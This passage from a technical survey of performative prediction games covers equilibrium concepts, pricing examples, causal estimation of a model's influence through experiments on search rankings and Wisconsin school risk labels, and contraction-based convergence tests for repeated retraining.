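With $\alpha=\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.75$ and $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, a learner that starts at 1, one of the two best decisions, has a loss of $-0.25$. Retraining moves it to 0.75 and then 0.56 as it approaches the stable point at 0. Each refit is correct for the current data, but the loss rises to $-0.14$ and then $-0.08$. Both $P$ and $Q$ are zero at the stable point, so the slope there doesn't reveal that other decisions are better. The one-learner theory bounds the distance between stable and optimal points by $2L_z\gamma/\alpha$, which is 1.5 here. Every allowed decision is within 1 of the stable point,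 so the bound rules none of them out. Miller and colleagues also show that widening the range of decisions can make the gap in loss between stable and optimal points arbitrarily large.

Accurate forecasts can be just as poor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an example in which a learner publishes a probability $p$ that an event will happen. The event then happens with probability $p+0.01$ if $p$ is at most one half, and $p-0.01$ otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A learner that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average and could barely improve on its own data. But its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible, because the event happens about half the time. A forecast of 0 would make the event almost impossible, and a forecast of 1 would make it almost certain, so either would have an expected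 squared error of only 0.01.

In both examples the data move in the same direction as the decision, so the learner could gain a lot by pushing the data further. The examples were constructed to show what can go wrong, so they don't indicate how often it does. They do show that convergence doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, even when $\rho$ is below 1.

### When the targets coincide

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that stability and joint optimality are equivalent in a particular regression game. Their motivating case is a set of hedge funds that forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. Every player sees the same features $s$ and predicts the same outcome $y$ with a linear model $x_i^\top s$, whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The outcome is

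$$y=\theta_0^\top s-\sum_j\lambda_j\,x_j^\top s+\text{noise},\qquad \lambda_j>0,$$

where $\theta_0$ describes the outcome without any forecasts. Each player's forecast thus pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, by a fixed fraction or multiple $\lambda_j$ of the forecast. The features and the noise do not respond, and every player's loss is its mean squared error.

The result follows from the split of the gradient. When player $i$ changes its weights, its forecast moves one way and the outcome moves the other, and both movements change its error in the same direction. This makes $Q_i=\lambda_iP_i$, so the player's full gradient is $(1+\lambda_i)P_i$. Its effect on the other players' losses is $R_i=\lambda_i\sum_{j\neq i}P_j$. At a stable point all players use the same weights, provided no feature is redundant, because they fit the same kind of model to the same data. All the $P_j$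 are then equal, and the gradient of the total loss is $(1+n\lambda_i)P_i$, where $n$ is the number of players. The player's full gradient and the gradient of the total loss are both positive multiples of $P_i$, so the stable point satisfies the first-order conditions for both, even with the restriction on the weights. Since the total loss is convex, the stable point is the joint optimum. It is also the Nash equilibrium.

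The traffic forecast is the simplest case of this. If two services publish forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the trip takes $45-0.25x_1-0.25x_2$ minutes on average, all three targets are 30 minutes.

Each assumption matters. The biased coin violates the assumption about noise, because a bolder forecast both shifts the coin's average and makes the coin more predictable. The pricing game violates the assumption about the loss, because a firm wants high demand, not just an accurate forecast of it. If the players predicted different outcomes, they would no longer share a best model, and a change that helped one could harm another. An important open problem, according to Farina and Perdomo, is to find natural conditions under which stable points are also optimal.

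Nash and stable equilibria also move closer together when each player is small. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that at a Nash equilibrium no firm could improve its loss on the existing data by more than $L_z$ times its performative power, where $L_z$ again bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Suppose $C$ forecasters share the influence on the biased coin equally, so that it responds to the average of their decisions. Their Nash equilibrium is then

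$$x=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon\,(1+1/C)} .$$

With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, a single forecaster chooses 0.33, two forecasters each choose 0.29, and ten each choose 0.26. The choice approaches the stable value of 0.25 as the number of forecasters grows. If the forecasters collude, they have the power of a monopolist and all choose 0.33.

### The case for each target

A stable equilibrium is the practical choice for an organisation that can only retrain, because ordinary retraining leads there if it converges. In a separable game, each player needs only its own data to retrain, and no model of how people respond. Aiming for a stable equilibrium gives up little when each player has little influence on its own data.

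But a stable equilibrium may not exist. Farina and Perdomo recall an example with one learner, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. The best forecast is one half, but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Only a mixture of several forecasts is stable.

Narang and colleagues consider a Nash equilibrium more natural once players take their own influence into account when they learn. In the running example, each firm does better by anticipating its own effect on demand, whatever its rival does. If firm 1 anticipates while firm 2 only retrains, the mark-ups settle at 6.45 and 8.06, and the expected losses are $-37.46$ for firm 1 and $-32.52$ for firm 2. If firm 2 anticipates too, its expected loss falls to $-35.16$. A stable equilibrium is therefore unlikely to last among firms that run pricing experiments. However, to aim for a Nash equilibrium,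 a player has to estimate $Q_i$, which it cannot do with data from a single deployment. Narang and colleagues also note that algorithms can generally find Nash equilibria only in monotone games.

Anticipation always leaves a single learner better off. With several players, it can leave all of them better off, as in the running example, or all of them worse off. Suppose that when a firm raises its mark-up by a dollar, 300 of the 400 rides it loses go to its rival instead of 200. The stable mark-up is then 9.09, with a loss of $-41.32$ per firm, and the Nash mark-up is 6.67, with a loss of $-40$. Each firm still gains by anticipating, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

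If all 400 rides go to the rival, the stable price and the joint optimum coincide at 10 dollars. When both firms charge the same price, total demand then doesn't depend on that price, so taking demand as given is correct for the two firms together, though not for either one alone. In that market, firms that only retrain on their own data end up charging the cartel price without any agreement. Narang and colleagues compared the two equilibria with the joint optimum in one set of ride-share data, but they leave open how the three compare in general.

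The joint optimum is a sensible target when one organisation controls all the players, such as a company that runs several pricing models. For independent firms it is mainly a benchmark, because no firm has a reason to stay there. In the original example, if one firm cuts its mark-up from 7.14 to 6.35 and its rival doesn't change its own, the firm gains 0.57 and the rival loses 1.13.

### Whose losses count

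Narang and colleagues call the joint optimum the social optimum, but the sum it minimizes includes only the players' losses. Passengers are not players in the ride-share game, and the joint optimum is worse for them than the Nash equilibrium, with a mark-up 89 cents higher and about 360 fewer rides a day. Those who still ride pay roughly 15,300 dollars a day more in total, while the firms' combined loss falls by only 1.1 thousand because the goodwill penalty offsets most of the extra income. Of the three targets, the Nash equilibrium has the lowest price and the most rides.

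The same problem arises when the loss function measures accuracy, as it does for the forecaster whose predictions decide whether a group avoids a shared loss. Góis and colleagues computed the trade-off between accuracy and welfare in simulations of such groups, and they argue that ignoring these side effects may do more harm than considering them. In the ride-share game, an analyst could account for passengers by adding a fare term to the objective.

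## Measuring how strongly decisions move the data

To reach the Nash price, firm 1 has to know that adding a dollar to its mark-up reduces its demand by 400 rides a day. It has a record of its own past prices and demand, and perhaps of its rival's prices too. But it usually can't estimate the effect from this record, because prices tend to change at the same time as other things that affect demand.

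### Why past records mislead

If firm 2 copies every price change firm 1 makes, firm 1 loses only 200 rides for each extra dollar. It would mistake the effect of both prices rising for the effect of its own price, and conclude that its influence is $-0.2$ instead of $-0.4$. Knowing firm 2's prices doesn't help, because the two prices always move together. If both firms anticipate an influence of $-0.2$, they settle at the joint optimum, a mark-up of 7.14, instead of the Nash mark-up of 6.25.

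An outside trend can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect of price on demand. Suppose both firms only retrain, and growth in the city raises base demand from 10 to 12. At the stable equilibrium, a firm's mark-up in dollars equals its mean demand in thousands, so both numbers rise from 8.33 to 10. In the firm's records, demand goes up by 1,000 rides for every extra dollar. This slope comes entirely from the firm's pricing rule, so it would be the same whatever the passengers' true response. If base demand stays constant, retraining converges and the price stops changing, so the firm has no price changes to compare.

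Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied the same problem for predictions about individuals. Let $s$ be a person's features, $\hat y$ the prediction and $y$ the outcome. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y \mid s,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat y)\,],$$

the average outcome for people with features $s$ if the learner gave them the prediction $\hat y$, whatever its current model would have predicted. The effect is identifiable if unlimited data from the current deployment would leave only one possible answer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it is not identifiable in general when the prediction is a fixed function of the features.

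For example, suppose that a bank predicts default risk as $\hat y=s$, where $s$ is a customer characteristic, and that the outcome $y$ is $0.5s+0.2\hat y$ on average. In the data, $y$ then averages $0.7s$, which could also happen if predictions had no effect. Data on more customers wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because customers with the same $s$ always received the same prediction.

### Where usable variation comes from

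The most reliable remedy is to randomise. Firm 1 could toss a coin every morning to decide whether to add 50 cents to its mark-up or subtract 50 cents. The toss is independent of the weather, the growth of the city and the rival's plans, so the difference in mean demand between high-price and low-price days estimates the firm's own influence. This works only if the rival doesn't react on the same day. If it copies the new price within the hour, firm 1 will measure $-0.2$ again.

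Experiments with small price changes take a long time. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 rides, firm 1 needs about 400 days to estimate its influence with a standard error of 0.1. Varying the price by 2 dollars in each direction would cut this to 25 days, but passengers would notice the changes.

Randomising prices across passengers gives far more data, but it may not measure the effect of changing prices for everyone. A passenger who rejects a high quote frees a driver for somebody else, so one passenger's price affects another's ride. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when people affect each other in this way, changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone. They also note that randomisation can be unacceptable. A bank, for instance, would have to assign interest rates at random.

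Some systems already contain variation that an analyst can use, for example when the deployed model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the bank's score were $\hat y=s+s^2$, the average outcome would be $0.7s+0.2s^2$. An analyst who knew that the direct effect of $s$ was linear could attribute the $s^2$ term to the prediction and recover the 0.2. But the analyst can't confirm linearity from the data, and would mistake any real curvature in the direct effect for an effect of the prediction. Retraining can also remove the curvature in the score that this method needs. With a direct effect of $0.5s$, the stable score is $0.625s$, which is linear.

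Researchers can also measure a prediction's effect when the model outputs categories. Two people on either side of a cutoff can be almost identical and still receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the effect of the category. This identifies the effect only near the cutoff, unless the features and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by adding simulated responses to Census income data. Giving the learner the past predictions as an extra input worsened its forecasts under a new model when the deployed model was deterministic and linear. When the deployed predictions were noisy, nonlinear or rounded, the extra input let the learner forecast outcomes under the new model about as well as if it had trained on those outcomes. To use this method, an organisation must store the prediction each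 person received, which benchmark datasets rarely include.

The remaining option is to calculate the response from a model of individual behaviour, but errors in the assumed costs and benefits carry over to the result. In the university example, where the influence is $v_1/c$, assuming half the true cost $c$ doubles the estimated influence.

### Performative power

Sometimes a regulator or a firm needs only a rough measure of influence, not a full distribution map. Performative power can serve this purpose, and *Performative Power* gives the exact definition. Take $N$ people, let $z_k$ be person $k$'s present data, and let $z_k(u)$ be the data that person would produce if firm $i$ alone switched to the decision $u$. The firm's performative power is

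$$P_i=\sup_{u}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb E\;\mathrm{dist}\big(z_k,\,z_k(u)\big),$$

the largest average change over the alternatives $u$ that the analyst wants to consider. The analyst also chooses the population and the distance. For a video platform, the people could be viewers and the data their watch time, or the people could be creators and the data the kind of videos they make.

A firm with low performative power $P$ has little to gain from steering the data. If a single firm fits its model to data from any past deployment, its performative risk is at most $4L_zP$ above the lowest achievable, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

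Any experiment gives a lower bound on $P_i$, since the firm could do at least what the experimenter did. A model of behaviour can give an upper bound. Suppose that acceptance by the firm is worth $\Delta$ more to people than their best alternative. Then nobody makes a change to their features that costs more than $\Delta$. Their features before and after the firm changes its decision are each within a cost of $\Delta$ of their original features, so the decision can move them by a cost of at most $2\Delta$. Better alternatives reduce $\Delta$ and therefore the firm's power.

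Competition can eliminate performative power. In the paper's model, two firms accept applicants above a cutoff, neither can operate at a loss, and applicants choose the firm with the lower cutoff. The firms undercut each other until any lower cutoff would lose money. If one firm then raises its cutoff, applicants go to the other firm and prepare the same application as before. No applicant's features change, so each firm's performative power is zero.

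The firm's own data can still be sensitive to its decision, since the firm that raised its cutoff has lost all its applicants. Performative power is zero here because it measures changes in people's features, not which firm they choose. In a pricing game, where the data are a firm's own demand, closer competition can make the data more sensitive to the firm's price. Evidence that competition has reduced performative power therefore does not justify assuming that $\gamma_i$ is small.

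### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera* without access to the search engine's algorithm.

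The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each search results page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed the page. The delay was about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, some hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one left the page unchanged. A participant who repeated a query got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the query or the website. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed each person's first four days and pages on which the extension couldn't reliably identify the results, which left 45,625 clicks.

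| Change to Google's page | Effect on the result originally in first place |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
| Moved down two places | share of clicks falls by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes added | loses 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only queries for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The effect of moving a result looked even larger on Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 queries.

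In every arrangement, whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so each ranking was close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that aren't personalised. If a search engine retrained on its own clicks, the data would support almost any order it had chosen. Randomising the order showed that Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results got when they were moved there. Ordinary click data would have hidden this difference.

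These are strong measurements of what happens on the page, because the arrangement was random. How well they apply to other users is less certain, since the researchers recruited the participants personally, though the Commission reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. To estimate the effect on a website's total traffic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two places. They also suppose that rearrangement removes about 53% of these clicks. Google could then redirect $0.8\times0.7\times0.53$, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. This estimate leaves out any response by the websites, which might redesign their pages or buy advertisements after a permanent change.

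### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts the chance that a pupil will graduate from high school on time and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. The system labels a pupil high risk if the predicted chance, plus an error margin of about 0.03, is below 0.785. If the label leads to effective help, graduation rates should jump at that cutoff.

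Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for the jump among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff. They estimated that a high-risk label rather than a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval $-2.0$ to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label rather than a low one was 2.2 points ($-2.7$ to 7.1). The estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points when they halved the window around the cutoff and 2.4 points when they doubled it, and both intervals still included zero.

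Adding the system's predictions to the pupils' features did not measurably improve forecasts of graduation. This is only weak evidence that the predictions had no effect on graduation, because pupils with the same features received different predictions only when the yearly retraining changed the model.

Later papers describe the Wisconsin result more strongly. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as empirical evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they cite the Wisconsin and search studies and call the assumption of a weak and smooth response "patently false in practice". The estimates above don't establish a jump, because they are consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit. They come from the 2023 version of the Wisconsin paper, which Perdomo and colleagues published at a conference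 in 2025.

If pupils' scores are spread out, the distribution map can be continuous even when individual pupils' outcomes jump at the cutoff. Moving the cutoff by 0.01 would relabel roughly 900 of the pupils in the analysis. At the estimated effect of 4.8 points, about 45 of them would have a different outcome, and a smaller move would affect fewer. The search study shows large jumps for single queries, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can swap the results. But a small change to the ranking model may swap results for only a few queries.

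### From estimates to constants

In the running example, suppose that experiments have given the correct influences, $-0.4$ for a firm's own price and $0.2$ for its rival's. A change of $(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$ in the two prices shifts firm 1's demand by $-0.4\Delta_1+0.2\Delta_2$. The largest shift per unit change in the joint decision is

$$\gamma_1=\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2}\approx0.45,$$

and $\gamma_2$ is the same. The curvature $\alpha$ and the gradient's response $\beta_i$ are both 1 and come from the loss function, so the firms don't have to estimate them. Combining the two firms as a root sum of squares gives the feedback constant

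$$\rho=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\beta_1\gamma_1}{\alpha}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\beta_2\gamma_2}{\alpha}\Big)^2}\approx0.63 .$$

To find the Nash equilibrium, each firm needs only its own influence of $-0.4$, which determines $Q_i$.

After 400 days of 50-cent experiments by both firms, each estimated influence has a standard error of about 0.1. If the true values were at the far ends of their 95% intervals, about $-0.6$ and $0.4$, then $\rho$ would be 1.02. So more than a year of experiments might not show whether $\rho$ is below 1.

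A difference in averages can also miss part of the response, because a decision can make demand more variable without changing its mean. The shift in the mean divided by the size of the price change is therefore only a lower bound on $\gamma_i$.

The bound is also likely to be too low when past decisions cover a narrow range, because $\gamma_i$ describes the worst case over all allowed decisions. Suppose both firms have only tried mark-ups between 5 and 6 dollars, and above 8 dollars many passengers switch to the bus, so each firm loses 1,200 rides per extra dollar instead of 400. The old data would give $\rho\approx0.63$, but the correct value above 8 dollars is 1.72. Retraining would push the firms towards that region, because the stable price calculated from the old data is 8.33.

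A similar problem affects forecasts of outcomes. Suppose each prediction shifts the outcome by $b$ times its value. If a learner ignores this shift and fits the old data perfectly, deploying its new model adds a mean squared error of $b^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. Doubling the difference quadruples the extra error, so Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang recommend changing the model in small steps and measuring again after each one. This takes many deployments, though, and Farina and Perdomo note that a platform with hundreds of thousands of new data points a day may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

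When there are several players, each can learn only part of the game from its own experiments. If firm 1 randomises its price, it learns how that price affects its own demand, and firm 2 can learn how it affects firm 2's demand if it sees the prices. Firm 1 learns how firm 2's price affects firm 1's demand only if firm 2's price also varies independently. Neither the search study nor the Wisconsin study varied the decisions of two organisations together, so neither measured how competitors affect each other's data. Some algorithms estimate the influence matrices while they search for a Nash equilibrium. Narang and colleagues used estimated demand in their ride-share simulations.

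## Checking whether retraining will reach a stable equilibrium

Once the two firms have measured how their prices move demand, they can calculate in advance whether repeated retraining will settle. Several tests do this by bounding how much of a change in one round's decisions carries over to the next, but they combine the players' effects on each other in different ways.

### The contraction theorem for several players

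Narang and colleagues extended the one-learner guarantee to games. Suppose the players deploy the joint decision $x$, collect data from $\mathcal D_i(x)$ and retrain, which gives a new joint decision $y$. If they had deployed $x'$ instead, they would have arrived at $y'$. The theorem states that

$$\|y-y'\|\le\rho\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\alpha}\Big)^2}.$$

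It assumes that the game is strongly monotone with constant $\alpha$ when the data stay fixed. In a separable game, this holds if every player's expected loss has curvature of at least $\alpha$.

For the proof, let $G_x(u)$ be the list of the players' average gradients at the joint decision $u$, with player $i$'s data drawn from $\mathcal D_i(x)$.

1. Changing the deployed decision from $x$ to $x'$ moves player $i$'s data by at most $\gamma_i\|x-x'\|$, so it changes player $i$'s gradient by at most $\beta_i\gamma_i\|x-x'\|$. The length of a list is the root of the sum of its squared parts, so for every $u$
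$$\|G_x(u)-G_{x'}(u)\|\le\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\beta_i^2\gamma_i^2}\;\|x-x'\|.$$
2. Retraining brings the gradients to zero, so $G_x(y)=0$ and $G_{x'}(y')=0$. If a decision lies at the edge of its allowed range, an inequality replaces the zero and the argument still works.
3. Strong monotonicity gives
$$\alpha\|y-y'\|^2\le\big(G_x(y)-G_x(y')\big)^\top(y-y').$$
Since $G_x(y)$ and $G_{x'}(y')$ are both zero, one can replace the other, and the right-hand side is at most $\|G_{x'}(y')-G_x(y')\|\,\|y-y'\|$.
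4. Applying step 1 at $u=y'$ and dividing by $\alpha\|y-y'\|$ gives the theorem.

If $\rho<1$, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that there is exactly one stable equilibrium and that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\rho$.

In a separable game, each player's own curvature $\alpha_i$ can replace the common $\alpha$, which otherwise has to be the smallest $\alpha_i$. For example, doubling firm 2's goodwill penalty would raise the firm's curvature to 2 and lower $\rho$ from 0.63 to 0.5.

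### Why more players make the test harder to pass

If $n$ players all have the same ratio $\beta_i\gamma_i/\alpha=s$, then $\rho=s\sqrt n$. With 100 players, $s$ has to be below 0.1 for $\rho$ to be below 1. Some games need a limit this strict. Suppose each player's best response rises by $s/\sqrt n$ for every unit that any player adds. If all $n$ players add one unit, every best response rises by $s\sqrt n$, so the increase grows with each round of retraining whenever $s\sqrt n$ is above 1.

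In other games the test is too strict. Suppose six ride-share firms compete instead of two. A firm still loses 400 rides a day when it raises its price by a dollar, and still gains 200 when all its rivals do, but each of the five rivals accounts for 40 of the 200. No firm is more exposed to its competitors than before, yet $\rho$ rises from 0.63 to 1.004, so the game no longer passes the test. This happens because $\gamma_i$ describes the worst change for player $i$, which here is mostly a change in firm $i$'s own price. The sum of squares allows for all six worst cases at once, but a one-unit change in the joint decision can't change all six prices by a full unit each.

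### The reflexivity matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro avoid this problem by keeping a separate number for each pair of players. Let $a_{ij}$ be the most that player $i$'s average gradient can change per unit change in player $j$'s decision. The reflexivity matrix $\Gamma$ has the entries

$$\Gamma_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\alpha_i}.$$

Player $i$'s best response moves by at most $\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}\|x_j-x_j'\|$ when the players' decisions change from $x$ to $x'$, by the same argument applied to one player at a time. The diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ describes player $i$'s effect on its own next decision.

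Suppose retraining is run twice, starting from different decisions. Let $d^t$ be the list of each player's distance between the two runs after $t$ rounds. Each entry of $d^{t+1}$ is at most the corresponding entry of $\Gamma d^t$, so $d^t\le\Gamma^t d^0$. The spectral radius $r(\Gamma)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $\Gamma$, is the factor by which repeated multiplication by $\Gamma$ grows or shrinks a list in the long run. If $r(\Gamma)<1$, the powers $\Gamma^t$ shrink to zero, and so do the distances between the two runs.

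To show that the players' decisions converge to a stable equilibrium, Mahrous and Di Pietro use the Perron–Frobenius theorem for nonnegative matrices. If $r(\Gamma)<1$, the theorem gives a positive weight $q_i$ for each player and a number $\kappa<1$ such that $\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}q_j\le\kappa q_i$ for every $i$. They then measure the distance between two sets of decisions by $\max_i\|x_i-x_i'\|/q_i$. If this distance is $D$, each player $j$'s decisions differ by at most $q_jD$, so player $i$'s best responses differ by at most $\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}q_jD\le\kappa q_iD$. Dividing by $q_i$ shows that one round shrinks the distance to at most $\kappa D$, so Banach's theorem applies again. We can choose $\kappa$ as close to $r(\Gamma)$ as we like.

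The two tests differ most when influence is sparse. In an example from Mahrous and Di Pietro, $k$ players stand in a ring, and each player is affected only by one neighbour. When that neighbour's decision moves by one unit, the player's best response moves by $c$. A disturbance is multiplied by $c$ each time it passes to the next player, so it dies out whenever $c<1$. The spectral radius is $c$, so the matrix test gives the right answer. The older test has $\rho=c\sqrt k$, so it requires $c<1/\sqrt k$. With 100 players and $c=0.9$, the error shrinks by 10% every round, but $\rho$ is 9 and the older test is not satisfied.

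The matrix test also does not depend on the units of each player's decision. If firm 2 recorded its mark-up in cents and firm 1 in dollars, the separable version of $\rho$ would rise from 0.63 to about 20, while $r(\Gamma)$ would stay at 0.6. Anyone using the older test should express all decisions in comparable units first.

However, $\rho<1$ guarantees that the ordinary distance to equilibrium shrinks in every round, while $r(\Gamma)<1$ does not. Suppose five players stand in a line instead of a ring, and each one's best response moves by 3 when the previous player's decision moves by 1. There is no loop, so $r(\Gamma)=0$ and retraining settles exactly after five rounds. But a one-dollar disturbance to the first player's price grows to 81 dollars by the time it reaches the last player, before it disappears. Mahrous and Di Pietro observed the same kind of temporary growth in simulations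 with 100 players. A company that could not tolerate such a swing would need to check the powers $\Gamma, \Gamma^2, \Gamma^3$ and so on, as well as the spectral radius.

### When an exact test is possible

The entries of $\Gamma$ give the sizes of effects but not their signs, so the matrix test can't account for effects that cancel. When best responses are linear in the deployed decisions, retraining has the form $x^{t+1}=b+Mx^t$, where the matrix $M$ keeps the signs. Retraining then converges from every starting point if and only if $r(M)<1$.

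*Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) studies a version of this problem in which two networks connect the players. On one, players partly cooperate, because each player's loss includes a penalty for differing from its neighbours. On the other, a player's decision affects its neighbours' data. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the paper's condition is both necessary and sufficient when losses are squared errors and responses are linear. This result doesn't carry over to other losses, whereas the reflexivity matrix works for any strongly convex loss.

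The table compares the three calculations. The last column gives the factor by which the error actually shrinks per round in the long run.

| System | $\rho$ | $r(\Gamma)$ | $r(M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, as in the running example | 0.632 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Six firms, each gaining 40 rides per dollar added by a rival | 1.004 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Three firms, each losing 600 rides per own dollar and gaining 250 per rival's dollar | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
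| Ring of 100 players with $c=0.9$ | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With three firms, both general tests fail but retraining converges. A firm's demand falls when it raises its own price and rises when its rivals raise theirs, so the effects partly cancel when all three prices rise together. A failed test therefore leaves stability undecided and, as Mahrous and Di Pietro stress, is not evidence of instability. Some systems above the threshold do oscillate or diverge.

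### The running example

With demand held fixed, a firm's best mark-up in dollars equals its mean demand in thousands. One round of retraining is therefore

$$x_1^{t+1}=10-0.4x_1^t+0.2x_2^t,\qquad x_2^{t+1}=10-0.4x_2^t+0.2x_1^t,$$

and the reflexivity matrix is

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\Gamma$ by the list $(1,1)$ gives $(0.6,0.6)$, so $r(\Gamma)=0.6$. Both tests predict convergence. If firm 1 starts at 10 dollars and firm 2 at cost, the mark-ups change as follows.

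| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 12.00 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 6.40 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 7.28 | 9.44 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 8.98 | 7.68 | 0.92 |
| Limit | 8.33 | 8.33 | 0 |

The firms keep overshooting because each one reacts to the last round's demand. In round 0, firm 2's low price attracts 12,000 rides a day, so it raises its mark-up to 12, loses customers and cuts it again. The gap between the two prices goes from 10 to $-6$, $3.6$ and $-2.16$, shrinking to 0.6 times its previous size each round. The average price settles faster, with its distance from 8.33 shrinking to 0.2 times its previous size each round. Both prices are within a cent of 8.33 after 13 rounds, while the bound from $\rho$ guarantees this after 15.

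For two similar firms, the choice of test hardly matters, but the accuracy of the measurements matters more. At the far ends of the confidence intervals from the 400-day experiments, $\rho$ is 1.02 and $r(\Gamma)$ is 1, so neither test could guarantee convergence.

Firms also don't retrain perfectly. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the firms' decisions miss the exact best response by at most $\bar\eta$ in the weighted distance every round, they end up within $\bar\eta/(1-\kappa)$ of the equilibrium. In the example, the weights are equal and $\kappa=0.6$, so if each firm's new price is off by up to 10 cents every round, prices eventually stay within 25 cents of the equilibrium price of 8.33. At $\kappa=0.99$, the bound for the same errors would be 10 dollars.

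### One gradient step per round

Exact retraining can be expensive, and when losses are not separable, each round requires the players to solve a whole game. In the repeated gradient method, each player instead takes one step against its gradient on the current data:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal X_i}\Big(x_i^t-\eta\;\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(x^t)}\nabla_i\ell_i(x^t,z_i)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{proj}$ moves a decision that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. The gradient includes only the term $P_i$, so the players still ignore their own influence on the data, and the method is designed to find the stable equilibrium.

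Narang and colleagues prove linear convergence for the step size $\eta=\alpha/L^2$ if $\rho<1/(2+\sqrt2)\approx0.29$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change with the decisions. The running example doesn't meet this condition. But the condition seems to come from that choice of step size, because their theorem for noisy gradients covers every $\rho<1$ if $\eta$ is below $\alpha(1-\rho)/(8L^2)$. For one learner, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that convergence can be guaranteed exactly when $\rho<1$. For $\rho\ge1$, it gives examples in which gradient descent fails for every sequence of positive step sizes.

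In the running example, a gradient step moves each price a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its retrained value. With $\eta=0.5$, the prices go from $(10,0)$ to $(8,6)$, $(8,7.6)$ and $(8.16,8.08)$. This is faster than full retraining because smaller moves avoid the overshoot. Any $\eta$ below 1.25 converges here, but the general theorem only permits steps up to about 0.046. Its limit is lower because it also covers games where the data move in the same direction as the decisions and keep pushing them away from equilibrium. In the pricing game, demand falls when a price rises, which pushes prices back toward equilibrium.

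### Learning from noisy samples

Even a single gradient step uses an average over the whole data distribution, which no player can observe. The repeated stochastic gradient method replaces this average with one data point per player:

$$z_i^t\sim\mathcal D_i(x^t),\qquad x_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal X_i}\big(x_i^t-\eta\,\nabla_i\ell_i(x^t,z_i^t)\big).$$

For the ride-share firms this is a simple rule. Each day, a firm moves its mark-up a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that day's demand:

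$$x_i^{t+1}=x_i^t+\eta\,(z_i^t-x_i^t).$$

If daily demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 rides and $\eta=1$, a firm's price keeps fluctuating around 8.33 dollars with a standard deviation of 1.14 dollars. With $\eta=0.1$, the standard deviation of the price falls to 20 cents, but the prices take about 30 days to get within 10 cents of equilibrium on average. With $\eta=0.05$, it falls to 14 cents, but the prices take even longer to get that close.

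Narang and colleagues resolve this trade-off with a step-decay schedule. The players begin with a fairly large step and keep it long enough to forget the starting point. They then halve the step and double the number of rounds, and repeat this until they reach the accuracy they want. Let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of the gradients, let $R$ bound the initial squared distance from equilibrium, and let $\epsilon$ be the target for the expected squared distance. The total number of rounds is at most of order

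$$\frac{L^2}{(1-\rho)\,\alpha^2}\log\frac{2R}{\epsilon}\;+\;\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\rho)^2\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}.$$

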